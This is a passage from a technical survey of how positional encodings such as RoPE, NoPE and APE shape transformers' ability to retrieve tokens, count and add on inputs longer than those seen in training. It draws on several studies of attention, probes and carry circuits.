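Urrutia and colleagues then construct a head for each operation, using a single rotating pair of coordinates that turns by $\theta$ per position. For Index, every token has the same key, and the query for the number $N$ is that key turned back by $N$ positions. The attention score for a token at distance $\delta$ is

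$$\cos\big((\delta-N)\,\theta\big),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 at $\delta=N$. This is the arrangement that Singh and colleagues found in their fixed-distance head, except that the angle of the query now depends on the token. The value matrix sets numbers to zero, which is why only letters are copied.

For Retrieval, the construction spaces the eight letters evenly around a circle, $\omega = 2\pi/8$ apart. A pair's first letter sets the angle of its key, and its second letter sets the angle of its query. If a key's letter is $g$ steps around the circle from the letter sought, the attention score is

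$$\cos(g\,\omega+\delta\theta).$$

The correct pair has $g=0$. In this case, rotation only makes matching harder, because it turns a distant token's key away from its letter's angle. With $\theta=0$, which amounts to NoPE, distance has no effect on the match.

There is some evidence that training produces the Index construction, but it is only a visual resemblance in one layer. In the number model's second layer, on the rotating pair that mattered most, the keys pointed in nearly the same direction, while the queries pointed in different directions depending on the number. The limits of each kind of head are better established because they are proved. Swapping two letters can change the right answer in the number task, but it can't change the output of a one-layer model whose only head is purely symbolic, so such a model can't perform Index. A purely positional head can't perform Retrieval,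 provided that no MLP after the head performs it instead.

### Discrepancy

Urrutia and colleagues measure how well a head separates the correct token from its rivals by the discrepancy, the gap between the highest and second-highest attention scores. A discrepancy of zero means that the head can't tell two tokens apart. They define it for each input length $L$ as the largest such gap over all inputs, and give these upper bounds for the constructed heads:

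$$\Delta_{\text{Index}}(L) \le \min\left\{1-\cos\theta,\ \frac{2\pi^2}{L^2}\right\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{Retrieval}}(L) \le 1-\cos(\omega-L\theta).$$

Index has two terms because slow and fast rotation each cause a problem. If the rotation is slow, the target's immediate neighbour scores only $1-\cos\theta$ less than the target. If it is fast, it completes a full turn within the input, and some distant tokens score almost as high as the target. At 0.8 radians per position, a full turn takes just under eight positions, so a token eight positions beyond the target scores 0.993, compared with 1 for the target.

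No speed avoids both problems on long inputs. Starting from zero, $L$ steps of the rotation give $L+1$ angles. If we divide the circle into $L$ equal arcs, two of these angles must fall in the same arc. The rotation therefore returns to within $2\pi/L$ of its starting point after at most $L$ steps, and the cosine of the remaining angle is at least $1-2\pi^2/L^2$.

Retrieval fails differently. The main source of interference is a distant pair whose letter is next to the correct one on the circle. The rotation moves that pair towards the correct angle by $\theta$ per position, so the difference in angle shrinks gradually.

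To evaluate the bounds, Urrutia and colleagues took average rotation speeds from one layer of each trained model, 0.8 for Index and 0.0027 for Retrieval. With $\omega = 0.785$, this gives:

| Input length | Upper bound for Index | Upper bound for Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.197 | 0.274 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.130 |

At both lengths, the $2\pi^2/L^2$ term sets the Index bound, so the exact value of its angle doesn't matter. The Retrieval bound depends heavily on the angle. It reaches zero at about 291 tokens with an angle of 0.0027, but that angle is the slowest average in any of the letter model's 12 layers. With an angle of 0.0049, the average in three other layers, it would reach zero at about 160 tokens.

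The bounds also assume that the worst rival is present in the input. With $\theta=0.8$, ten tokens and a final 5, no token is far enough from the target for the rotation to complete a full turn, and the gap is 0.303, above the stated bound of 0.197. The comparison at length 100 still holds. The numbers in the task go up to 16, so at least 83 tokens lie beyond the target, and by the same argument the Index gap is at most about 0.003.

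### Longer inputs

To test length generalization, Urrutia and colleagues added tokens at the start of the input. The distances among the pointers and the answer stayed the same, so the task became no harder in principle. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to length 850, which they count as 53 times the original length (50 times if the query token is included). The number model barely generalized.

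The ranking agrees with the bounds, but the letter model did far better than its bound suggests, since the constructed head can have a gap of zero at 291 tokens. The trained heads probably did better because they have 64 rotating pairs instead of one, which leaves much more room to keep eight letters apart. The proofs apply only to the constructed heads, not to trained models.

The number model failed on the longer inputs even though the required offsets did not grow. Under RoPE, the correct token's attention score in the first layer was therefore the same as in the short input, so the added tokens must have interfered. Either one of them outscored the correct token, or together they diluted its attention weight. Urrutia and colleagues report only accuracy on the longer inputs, so their results don't show which happened.

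### Why a variable offset is harder than a fixed one

The RoPE head of Singh and colleagues also had extra tokens beyond its target but kept its accuracy at three times the trained length. One difference is the number of rotating pairs used to choose the token. For $K=2$, that head had 32 pairs, and a distant token rarely lines up with the target in all of them at once. With only 8 pairs, the head still scored 1.00 at trained lengths but dropped to 0.64 at length 32 and 0.41 at length 48.

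A head that reads its offset from the query could use many pairs too, but it has more to learn. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, write the RoPE attention score in terms of lengths and angles. Up to a constant factor, it is

$$\sum_c \mu^q_c\,\mu^k_c\cos\big(\delta\theta_c+\varphi^q_c-\varphi^k_c\big),$$

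where $\mu^q_c$ and $\mu^k_c$ are the lengths of the query and key in pair $c$, and $\varphi^q_c$ and $\varphi^k_c$ are their angles before rotation. For the score to peak at distance $N$ in every pair, the difference $\varphi^q_c-\varphi^k_c$ has to equal $-N\theta_c$. A fixed-offset head needs one such set of angles. A head for the number task needs a different set for each of 16 numbers, and the keys must keep nearly the same angles whatever token they belong to, because any change in a key's angle shifts the preferred distance.

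If the number mostly affects one or two fast pairs, the score has several near-peaks. The head can learn to suppress those at distances up to 16, where they would cause errors in training, but nothing trains it to suppress those further back. This would explain why the number model failed while a fixed-offset head kept working. This explanation is an inference, because nobody has trained the two kinds of head side by side and compared them on longer inputs. In the closest experiment, by Singh and colleagues, a single head learned to retrieve the token one or three places back depending on the query. Its accuracy was 1.00 at trained lengths, and they don't report accuracy at longer ones.

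Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that RoPE models can perform poorly on variable offsets even without longer inputs. In their task, a model has to find a given character in a string and then output the character a given number of places to its left or right. RoPE averaged 11% over three runs. Their own encoding, PoPE, which stops the content of queries and keys from changing the angles, averaged 95%. This task is harder than Index because it combines a symbolic search with a positional step. RoPE's low score shows a failure to learn the task rather than to generalize to longer inputs.

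### From one head per layer to large models

Using one head per layer makes the operations easy to see, but it may make them look tidier than they are in larger models. When Singh and colleagues gave their two-offset model a second head, it still scored 1.00 at trained lengths, but they could no longer attribute the three-place lookup to either head. A large model could likewise divide Index among several heads, none of which looks purely positional.

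Urrutia and colleagues therefore tested one-hop versions of both tasks on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic. They turned reasoning off, so the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Average accuracy over five runs was:

| Length | GPT-5.4, number | GPT-5.4, letter | GPT-5.5, number | GPT-5.5, letter | Sonnet 3.7, number | Sonnet 3.7, letter |
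|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

GPT-5.4 shows the clearest contrast because it solved both tasks at length 12. The other two models already did poorly on the number task at that length, so their low scores at greater lengths are weaker evidence of an effect of length. The selection of models also favoured the letter task, because a model had to score at least 85% on it at length 16 to be included, with no such requirement for the number task.

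The prompts also differ from the controlled test because the number can be as large as the list is long, so longer prompts can require larger offsets as well as adding more tokens. All three models also accept inputs of many thousands of tokens, so a list of 300 items is not long for them.

The results show that these models are better at following a symbol than at counting back a given number of places in a single step. They do not show which heads are responsible, because computing the positional and symbolic scores requires the attention weights, which outside researchers can't obtain for these closed models. A model might fail because a positional head picks the wrong token, because attention is diluted, or because it never learned an operation like Index and estimates the position in some other way.

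## Counting

Counting tests how well explanations based on position apply beyond retrieval. A retrieval task has one correct token, so a failing head either attends to the wrong place or gives the right place too little weight. In counting, every matching token adds to the answer.

### Three ways to count

If a model counts every token, the count at each token equals its position. A model with APE can learn to output "7" at the seventh position. On longer inputs, it needs a trained vector for each new position and a learned link from that vector to the right number.

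A model can also count by averaging, much as a NoPE decoder can work out positions from the weight on a start marker. If a head attends equally to the marker and to the $c$ tokens that match the one being counted, the marker's weight is $1/(c+1)$, and an MLP can recover $c$ from it. This gets harder as the count grows. Going from one match to two lowers the weight from 1/2 to 1/3, but going from 100 to 101 lowers it by only about 0.0001. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use, the weights for 189 and 190 matches (1/190 and 1/191) round to the same value.

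*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) constructs a one-layer transformer that counts in much this way. Its MLP must get wider as the maximum input length grows. The matching tokens' attention scores must also exceed the other tokens' scores by a growing margin, because attention dilution would otherwise give the other tokens too much weight. The construction outputs the count as a single numerical value. A language model chooses among number tokens, but it still has to distinguish the same closely spaced weights.

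A transformer can also count by writing out a running total, such as "apple 1, pear 2, plum 3". Each new number depends only on the last one, so the model never has to recover a large count from a small attention weight. It still has to find the next item in the original list. An induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current context and copies the token that followed it, can do this if the items differ. If every item is the same word, the model has to track its place by position.

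### Separating new positions from new numbers

Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, trained small transformers to output, at every token, how many times the letter a had appeared so far. For the input a a a, the correct output is 1 2 3. Training inputs contained up to 50 a's, and test inputs contained up to 100. The models computed all their answers in parallel, so they could not use earlier answers as a running total.

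At the 51st letter, the position, the number word and the count are all new. To make the positions familiar, Chang and Bisk used a random start, which begins each training input's position IDs at a random number and so trains the IDs that longer inputs use. The number words need training too, because each number is a single token and a model that has never output 51 has no reason to produce it. Chang and Bisk tried three ways of teaching them:

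- **Succession:** the training data also includes the plain sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100.
- **Helper token:** the model counts b's up to 100 but a's only up to 50.
- **Shifted start:** a number in front of the letters sets where the count begins, so 40 a a a continues with 41 42 43. The model can learn to output 90 without ever seeing more than 50 letters.

Two other formats lengthen the input but keep the answers small. In modular counting, the count restarts after every ten letters. In selective counting, the input mixes ten different symbols, and the model outputs how many times the current symbol has appeared, which is never more than ten.

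Besides the encodings already described, Chang and Bisk tested a scalar encoding, which stores the position as a single number in one coordinate of the token's vector. The table gives the accuracy of four-layer models beyond the trained length, in percent:

| Format | NoPE | Sinusoidal | APE | RoPE | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helper token | 100 | 71.7 | 69.3 | 100 | 99.8 |
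| Shifted start | 46.1 | 48.6 | 51.9 | 98.9 | 83.8 |
| Modular | 11.8 | 100 | 100 | 11.8 | 12.1 |
| Selective | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.5 | 98.2 |

These are the best results from five training runs, each measured at its best point in training, so they show what a model can reach rather than its typical performance. On the shifted-start format, the median was 96.6% for RoPE and 30.7% for the scalar encoding.

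Succession did not help. The models learned to recite the numbers perfectly but did not learn from this which number goes with which quantity. The helper token worked much better, but it is an easier test because the model has already counted to 100 with another letter. Only the shifted start keeps counts above 50 out of training while still teaching the number words.

RoPE's accuracy on that format fell as the tests got longer. Models trained on 50 letters scored 98.9% in tests up to 100 letters but 22.1% in tests up to 200. Models trained on 25 letters scored 84.3%, 30.9% and 11.4% in tests up to 50, 100 and 200. Because these figures cover only the letters beyond the trained length, they correspond to about 21, 23 and 20 correct answers. These models seem to have extended their count by a roughly fixed amount, so longer tests mostly added letters that they got wrong.

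An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates an internal state after each token, scored 100% on every format Chang and Bisk reported for it, which was all of them except succession. It can keep a running total in that state. A transformer that computes all its answers in parallel needs another layer each time it passes a total from one token to the next, so it would run out of layers after a few steps.

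### Why different encodings suit different formats

NoPE and RoPE failed at modular counting even at trained lengths when every token was the same letter. Identical tokens have identical value vectors, and attention's weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, whatever the weights. RoPE changes the attention weights but not the values, so for any parameter setting the last letter ends up with exactly the same vector as the first. Adding a start marker breaks this symmetry, and both then reached 100% at trained lengths. At longer lengths, NoPE scored at most 10.1% and RoPE at most 41.6%.

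APE and sinusoidal encoding put position directly into the token's vector. Chang and Bisk propose that models using these encodings find the first letter and compute the difference between its position ID and the current one, modulo 10. As evidence, they show that the models' internal vectors form ten clusters, one for each remainder of the position ID. The scalar encoding produced no such clusters, although a model using it could identify the first token. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that counting by position can work on longer inputs once training has covered their position IDs.

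Selective counting requires a head to attend to matching symbols regardless of distance. RoPE's dependence on distance probably interferes with this, as in the searches for distant symbols that Jerad and colleagues tested. In one-layer models, Chang and Bisk found that the attention score between two given symbols varied most with their positions under RoPE and least under APE.

The random start doesn't change the distances between tokens, so RoPE models still encountered distances above 50 for the first time in the shifted-start test. They did best on this format anyway, so new distances can't have been the main obstacle for the other encodings.

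The experiments date from 2024 and used models with at most four layers, but later work found a similar limit. In a revised version of their paper, Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers to count tokens in sequences of length 50 and tested them on lengths up to 400. The error rose sharply as soon as the sequences exceeded the trained length. With a vocabulary of 32, the average count also rises from 1.6 at length 50 to 12.5 at length 400. The experiment therefore confirms the failure but does not separate the effect of new lengths from that of larger counts, which Chang and Bisk tried to do.

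### Averages and absolute counts

Softmax attention creates a difficulty that has nothing to do with finding the right tokens. Take the sequence 1 1 0 and the same sequence doubled, 1 1 0 1 1 0. Suppose that the final token attends to both sequences without any position information. Let $w_1$ and $w_0$ be the exponentials of its scores for a one and a zero, and $v_1$ and $v_0$ their values. The head's outputs on the two sequences are

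$$\frac{2w_1v_1+w_0v_0}{2w_1+w_0} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4w_1v_1+2w_0v_0}{4w_1+2w_0}.$$

The factor of 2 cancels, so the outputs are equal. The head's output can reflect that two thirds of the digits are ones, but not whether there are two ones or four.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove that this holds for any number of layers if the model has neither a positional encoding nor a causal mask. Without them, after the first layer, all ones share one vector and all zeros share another, in the same proportions as before, so the same argument applies to the next layer. The model therefore gives the same answer for both sequences and can't count.

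Language models that generate text have a causal mask, which weakens the result considerably. In the doubled sequence, the fourth token can attend only to 1 1 0 1, three quarters of which are ones. No token in the short sequence attends to that proportion of ones, so the second layer receives different information. A start marker also distinguishes the two sequences, because with even attention its weight is 1/4 in the short sequence and 1/7 in the doubled one.

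Barbero and colleagues also study models with a causal mask, comparing a long sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. They prove that the final token's vectors in the two cases become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that the token vectors stay bounded and position information fades to zero with distance. With finite precision, the two vectors eventually round to the same numbers, so the model gives both sequences the same count, and at least one count is wrong.

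RoPE does not clearly meet the condition on position, because its rotations never fade out. Barbero and colleagues' measurements are therefore more informative about real models than the theorem alone. In Gemma 7B, an open Google model that uses RoPE, the difference between the two vectors was close to the limit of numerical precision after about 50 repeated digits. This happened later when the digits were more varied. The measurements show that the vectors become hard to distinguish, but not that this caused any particular wrong answer.

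Averaging also becomes less reliable with a large vocabulary. If each token type has its own direction in the vector, an average records the share of every type separately. Once there are more types than coordinates, some directions must overlap, and the shares interfere. Yehudai and colleagues trained models with vectors of 16 to 64 coordinates and found that errors rose as the vocabulary grew, until the models did no better than guessing the average count. With larger vectors, the decline began at larger vocabularies. This failure occurs even at lengths seen in training.

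### Repeated words in pretrained models

Large pretrained models also miscount short lists, even though the positions in those lists are common in training. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five of these models how often "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples separated by spaces, and three got it wrong. Venkatesh also used entropy to measure how evenly the final token spread its attention over the list. Higher entropy means more even attention, and perfectly even attention over ten tokens would give 2.30 using natural logarithms.

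| Model | Answer | Average attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 2.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 2.05 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10 | 2.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 2.13 |

The failing and succeeding models have nearly the same entropy, which is evidence against the idea that the failing models concentrate on only a few apples. Venkatesh draws the same conclusion from a comparison with a list where a banana replaces one apple, but that comparison is less useful because all five models miscounted that list too.

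Entropy measures how evenly attention is spread, not where it goes or what the head does with it. The figures also average over all layers, so a single faulty head could go unnoticed. Because they cover only attention within the list, they can't show whether the list as a whole received too little weight.

Changing the repeated word provides a better argument against a purely positional explanation. When Venkatesh replaced "apple" with the digit 1, Llama 3.2 1B correctly answered 10. The list still had ten items, so the model's answer depended on what they were.

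Venkatesh used linear probes, which are simple regressions, to test whether the models had the right count internally. The probes predicted the number of apples from a token's internal vector. In Llama 3.2 1B, they explained more than 99% of the variation in the count at every layer after the embedding, even though the model's answer was wrong. Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly but fails to express it.

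The probes don't fully support this conclusion. Each extra apple also makes the prompt longer, so a probe could be detecting length instead of the number of apples. A transformer can obtain the prompt's length from the attention weight on its start token, without identifying any apples. The probes do show that the final token contains enough information to work out the answer in this format, but not whether the model has already done so.

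Venkatesh then passed the vectors between layers through the model's output step to find where the wrong answer appears. In Llama 3.2 1B, the highest-scoring number changed from 12 to 8 at the MLP in layer 14. Setting that MLP's output to zero left the answer for ten apples at 8 and changed the answer for twelve from 8 to 16. In Llama 3.2 3B, replacing the output of a late MLP with its average on another task changed the answer for ten apples from 14 to 11 and shifted the scores towards the correct number at every length tested.

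These interventions are causal evidence that late MLPs help produce the wrong answers, but they do not show that an MLP overwrites a finished, correct count. Before the MLP, the leading number was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 apples in the smaller model, and 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 apples in the larger one. Removing the MLP's contribution also did not restore the right answer for ten apples in either model.

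### Lists of different items

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven larger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of 3 to 15 items. The models made different mistakes on identical prompts. Qwen 2.5 32B counted every list of ten common words correctly but only 5% of lists with eleven, often answering 12. When Llama 3.1 70B miscounted common words, its answer was almost always too low.

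Attention dilution should make a model steadily worse at counting as lists grow, so it can't easily explain why Qwen fails at eleven items and recovers at twelve. Ait Hou and colleagues also tested lists of random strings, which have about four times as many tokens per item, and all seven models counted these more accurately than common words. Random strings are easier to tell apart, which may have helped, but the extra tokens weren't the main problem.

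When a model answered incorrectly, their probes still recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases. Probes trained on the same vectors to recover the model's wrong answer succeeded in only 40% to 76%. Prompt length may have helped the first set of probes here too, but the contrast suggests that the wrong answer forms late.

However, the probes did not extend to larger counts. When Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items, it predicted roughly 10 for every list of 11 to 15. A probe trained on all counts except one could usually predict the missing one. The vectors therefore distinguish the counts, but not along a single line that a simple readout can extrapolate indefinitely. This resembles the shifted-start failure in small transformers, although here the probe, rather than the transformer, fails to extrapolate.

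Ait Hou and colleagues also tested whether the same fix would work across models. Qwen and Gemma 2 27B both tend to replace odd counts with nearby even ones. Multiplying the output of a late MLP by −0.5 corrected 20% of these errors in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma. In Qwen 32B, the change altered the model's preference for certain numbers more than it improved its counting. In a wider test on that model, it corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

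Asking the models to list the items before giving a number greatly raised accuracy, to between 97% and 100% in the three models tested this way (Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 2 32B). Written steps let a model build up its answer instead of recovering it all at once. But when Yehudai and colleagues asked the much smaller Gemma 2 2B to reason step by step, its errors still grew severely as lists got longer, and it sometimes inserted items that were not in the list.

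### Which counting failures are positional

The clearest positional failure occurs when NoPE and RoPE models are given rows of identical letters. Without a start marker, no choice of weights can make their output depend on position. RoPE's difficulty with selective counting is probably positional too, because the task required the models to ignore distance and their attention scores still varied with it. Nobody has yet shown that removing this variation from the trained models corrects their counts.

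The shifted-start failures of NoPE, APE and sinusoidal encoding need another explanation, which is probably the larger counts. With four layers, all three handled selective counting perfectly on equally long inputs whose counts stayed within the trained range, so length alone doesn't explain the failures. The averages that represent larger counts may be too close together for the model to distinguish, or the MLP may not have learned to decode them. Chang and Bisk measured only the outputs for this format, so either is possible.

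For short lists in pretrained models, the interventions suggest that errors arise in the readout, the late steps that turn internal information into an answer. They don't rule out attention as a cause, because both 2026 studies changed MLP outputs or token vectors and left the attention weights alone. The cause of failures on lists of hundreds of items is even harder to identify. Barbero and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5's errors grew rapidly with length and that its most common answer by far was 100. A model might give a familiar round number because its attention is diluted, because averaging has erased the difference between nearby counts, or because it never learned to count that far.

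## Addition in small trained transformers

Like copying, addition involves a growing offset, and like counting, it requires a calculation once attention has found the right tokens. For each digit of the answer, attention must find the two digits of equal significance (both units digits, both tens digits and so on) and the information that determines whether the previous column produced a carry. The model then adds the two digits and any carry, and writes the last digit of that sum.

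### Reversed format and zero-padding

In ordinary notation, a model writes the most significant digit of the answer first, and that digit can depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, the answer to 499+500 starts with 9 and the answer to 499+501 starts with 1. The reversed format writes the least significant digit first, so 128+367=495 becomes 821+763=594. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) proves that an algorithm working in this order needs only the two digits in the current column and the carry from the previous one at each step.

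The model can recover the carry from the previous column, even though the sequence doesn't contain it. That column produced a carry exactly when its two digits add up to more than its answer digit, whether or not it received a carry itself. In the example, 8+7 is more than 5, so the next column is 2+6+1=9. The model therefore needs at most five tokens to compute each answer digit (two digits from each number and the latest digit of the answer), however long the numbers are. Zhou and colleagues give this locality as their reason for using the reversed format.

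*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* tested the format on three-digit sums, using a six-layer model with APE and reversing only the answer. With answers in the ordinary order, accuracy levelled off slightly above 85% even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, the model learned the task perfectly from about 2,500 examples.

This made addition easier to learn but did not produce length generalization. Models struggled even when the training data included many lengths and left out just one. If the missing length is shorter than the longest training length, every position vector it needs has been trained, so untrained vectors can't explain the failure.

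Zero-padding adds leading zeros to shorter numbers so that the numbers being added have the same number of digits, as in 007+128=0135. Without it, the distance between matching digits depends on the length of each number. Padding every number to the length of the longest in the test can also hide the effect of length, because this distance is then the same for short and long sums. If numbers are padded only to the longest in their own sum, the distance still grows with the length of the sum.

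### How the offsets grow

Suppose that both numbers have $n$ digits, without further padding, and that all three numbers are reversed. Let $a_k$, $b_k$ and $c_k$ be the digits of the first number, the second number and the answer in column $k$, where column 1 holds the units. Counting positions from 0, $a_k$ stands at $k-1$, $b_k$ at $n+k$ and $c_k$ at $2n+1+k$. A decoder predicts each token from the one before it, so the token at position $2n+k$ has to find both digits in column $k$. The two offsets are

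$$(2n+k)-(n+k)=n \qquad\text{and}\qquad (2n+k)-(k-1)=2n+1.$$

The column number $k$ cancels, so the same two offsets work for every digit of the answer, but they depend on $n$. The model must look back 3 places for one number and 7 for the other when the numbers have three digits, and 10 and 21 places when they have ten.

A head that has learned to look three places back keeps doing so on longer inputs. The RoPE head of Singh and colleagues did this, and in their task it was the correct rule. In a ten-digit sum, a head that looks three places back would attend to the eighth digit of the second number instead of the first. Training on several lengths doesn't remove the difficulty, because the model then has to work out $n$ and choose the offsets to match. A model trained on three to ten digits has never had to use the offsets 11 and 23 together, as an eleven-digit sum requires.

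Other formats have different offsets but the same problem:

| Format | Offset to the second number | Offset to the first number |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers reversed | $n$ | $2n+1$ |
| Only the answer reversed | $2k-1$ | $n+2k$ |
| Ordinary order, answer padded to $n+1$ digits | $n+1$ | $2n+2$ |

When only the answer is reversed, the offset to the second number in any given column doesn't depend on $n$, but it grows from column to column and reaches $2n-1$ in the last one. Longer sums therefore still need offsets that training never required.

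*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) includes an addition task in which offsets grow with length but no carrying is needed. Each number is written with its units digit first, and the model outputs only the units digit of the sum. For two $n$-digit numbers, the model must attend from the equals sign to the tokens $n$ and $2n+1$ positions back. An ordinary relative encoding worked only at trained lengths, while one that measured distances to special tokens such as the plus sign also worked at longer lengths. That changing the encoding fixed the failure is causal evidence that position was the obstacle in this task. Digit-index hints and coupled position IDs, covered in later sections, instead label the digits that belong together.

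### Relative encoding with fixed padding

Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) report an apparent counterexample in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*. They trained models on numbers of up to five digits and tested them on numbers of up to 20. One model, with a relative encoding that adds to each key a trained vector for its distance from the query, scored 99.9% on ten-digit sums, 97.2% on 15-digit sums and 21.3% on 20-digit sums. The same model with APE scored 1.8% on six-digit sums and 0% on longer ones.

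However, Jelassi and colleagues padded all numbers to the test length with a special token. With 20 places per number, matching places in the two numbers are always 21 apart, whether the numbers have five digits or 20. The model therefore learned this distance during training. The comparison is good evidence that the encoding matters, since both models received the same padded inputs, but it doesn't show that a relative encoding can handle a distance that grows with the length of the numbers.

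Jelassi and colleagues attribute APE's failure to the model having to learn the rules of addition separately for every position. No training number had a digit in the sixth place, so the model never learned to add there. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) describes the same point as a symmetry. Shifting both numbers by the same amount leaves the rule unchanged, and relative encoding builds this in. Appending zeros to the training numbers, turning 12+34 into 1200+3400, might teach APE the symmetry, but the model could also learn a false rule because the digits after the shifted number would always be zeros.

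### Attention maps that break at the trained length

In *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, Duan, Shi and Xu (2023) studied what attention does when addition fails. Their two main tasks were Successor, which adds 1 to a number, and Addition. Their models have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. The decoder attends to the input through cross-attention, whose map has a row for each answer token and a column for each input token. They reversed only the answer's digits, so 0123+0748 gives 1780.

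The training numbers had at most seven digits, and fewer than 5% of them had more than six. Models with sinusoidal encoding and with RoPE scored 100% on six-digit inputs and 0% on ten-digit inputs in both tasks. Models with ALiBi already scored close to zero beyond three or four digits, so they failed to learn the task rather than failing to generalize to longer inputs.

Successor requires cross-attention to start at the last input digit and move one digit left at each step, which makes a line from the top right to the bottom left of the attention map. Duan and colleagues show the map of one head in the last decoder layer for a 20-digit number. The line is correct up to the hundred-thousands digit and then breaks, and the answer goes wrong at the same place. In Addition, one head follows the first number and another follows the second, and both also work only up to the trained length.

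These maps are only correlational evidence that misplaced attention caused the errors. In the Successor map, the head also found the end of a 20-digit number and failed only at the seventh step. Duan and colleagues pad the inputs with leading zeros to an unspecified fixed length. If training used the same length as testing, the last six digits were always in familiar positions, and the failure began at the seventh from the end, where fewer than 5% of the training numbers had a nonzero digit.

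### Forcing attention onto the right digits

Duan and colleagues next restricted attention by hand. They placed matching digits side by side and set the attention scores outside a small moving window to minus infinity. They then trained models on the same short sums and got these accuracies on Addition, in percent:

| Position information, with the window | 6 digits | 10 digits | 60 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
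| Sinusoidal | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 99.95 | 99.81 | 99.35 |
| Sinusoidal, with position IDs repeating 0, 1, 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first and last rows differ only in their position IDs, so comparing them gives causal evidence that the new position values were harmful even though the window kept attention near the right digits. The model may have attended to the wrong token within the window, or later layers may have incorrectly processed vectors with unfamiliar position values.

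A second method, Attention Bias Calibration, derives the restriction from a trained model:

1. Train an ordinary model until it is nearly perfect at the trained lengths.
2. Run it on a sample of the training inputs, record the attention scores of each head in the last decoder layer, and average them over the inputs. This gives one matrix per head.
3. Average each matrix along its diagonals, its anti-diagonals (which run from top right to bottom left) and its columns, so that every line has a single value.
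4. Extend these lines across a larger matrix that fits the long inputs. Each cell receives the value of its line minus the highest line value. Cells below a strict threshold, and cells on no extended line, receive minus infinity. If several lines cross, keep the largest value.
5. Train a new model on the same short inputs, adding the finished matrix to the attention scores of the corresponding head in every layer.

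If no line in a head passes the threshold, the method sets that head's whole matrix to zero, which leaves the head unrestricted. Retraining took between a hundredth and a tenth of the original training time. The new model scored 99.9% on 20-digit sums and 99.8% on 60-digit sums. It scored 100% on Successor and on multiplication by a single digit, both up to 60 digits.

Much of the solution is built into the method, and only the choice of lines for each head comes from the trained model. Duan and colleagues chose the three directions in which to search for lines and assumed that a line found in short inputs continues unchanged in long ones. The minus infinities remove all competing tokens, which also prevents attention dilution.

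For anti-diagonals, the method also aligns the top right corners of the small and large matrices. The new model therefore starts at the end of the input, whatever its length, which handles the growing offset for the second number. The first number ends $n+1$ tokens earlier, a distance that also grows unless padding keeps it fixed. The published steps don't cover how the line for the first number moves, so the method may partly depend on padding here too.

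The result is causal evidence about the new model. Trained on six-digit sums with its attention confined to the right digits, it learned to add and carry, and it could do both at 60 digits. This supports the view that finding the right digits is the main obstacle. It doesn't prove that the original model's later steps would have worked, because Duan and colleagues trained a new model instead of correcting the failing one's attention. The method also needs a model that already works at short lengths, so it couldn't be used on Parity (deciding whether a binary number has an odd number of ones). The ordinary model never learned that task, although a model with the hand-made window did.

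### A circuit for carrying

Confining attention shows that a model can carry, but not how. Kruthoff (2024) examined the internals of small models to find out how, in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*. The main models have two layers, two heads per layer and RoPE. They read a three-digit sum followed by three equals signs and output one answer digit at each equals sign, in ordinary order. They output all three digits at once, so they can't use earlier answer digits and must work out every carry from the input.

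The trained models made no mistakes on three-digit sums. Their attention maps suggest that the first layer combines the digits in each column. In the second layer, one head, which Kruthoff calls the decision head, brings in information about the column to the right. The final MLP then adds the carried 1. Kruthoff tested these roles by setting the output of each component to zero. For the hundreds digit, the accuracies averaged over six training runs were:

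| Type of sum | Without the decision head | Without the final MLP |
|---|---|---|
| No carries | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| A carry into the hundreds only | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Without the final MLP, 86% of the sums that needed the carry were exactly 1 too low in the hundreds digit. Without the decision head, the models still added the carry whenever it was needed, but also added it to about half of the sums that didn't need it. This is causal evidence that, at the trained length, the decision head helps determine whether to carry and the MLP adds the carry.

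*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) finds a similar division in a model trained on five-digit sums, where some heads handle digit addition and others handle the use of carries. The evidence comes from attention patterns, and the number of heads was chosen to make the division as clear as possible, so another model might mix the two jobs.

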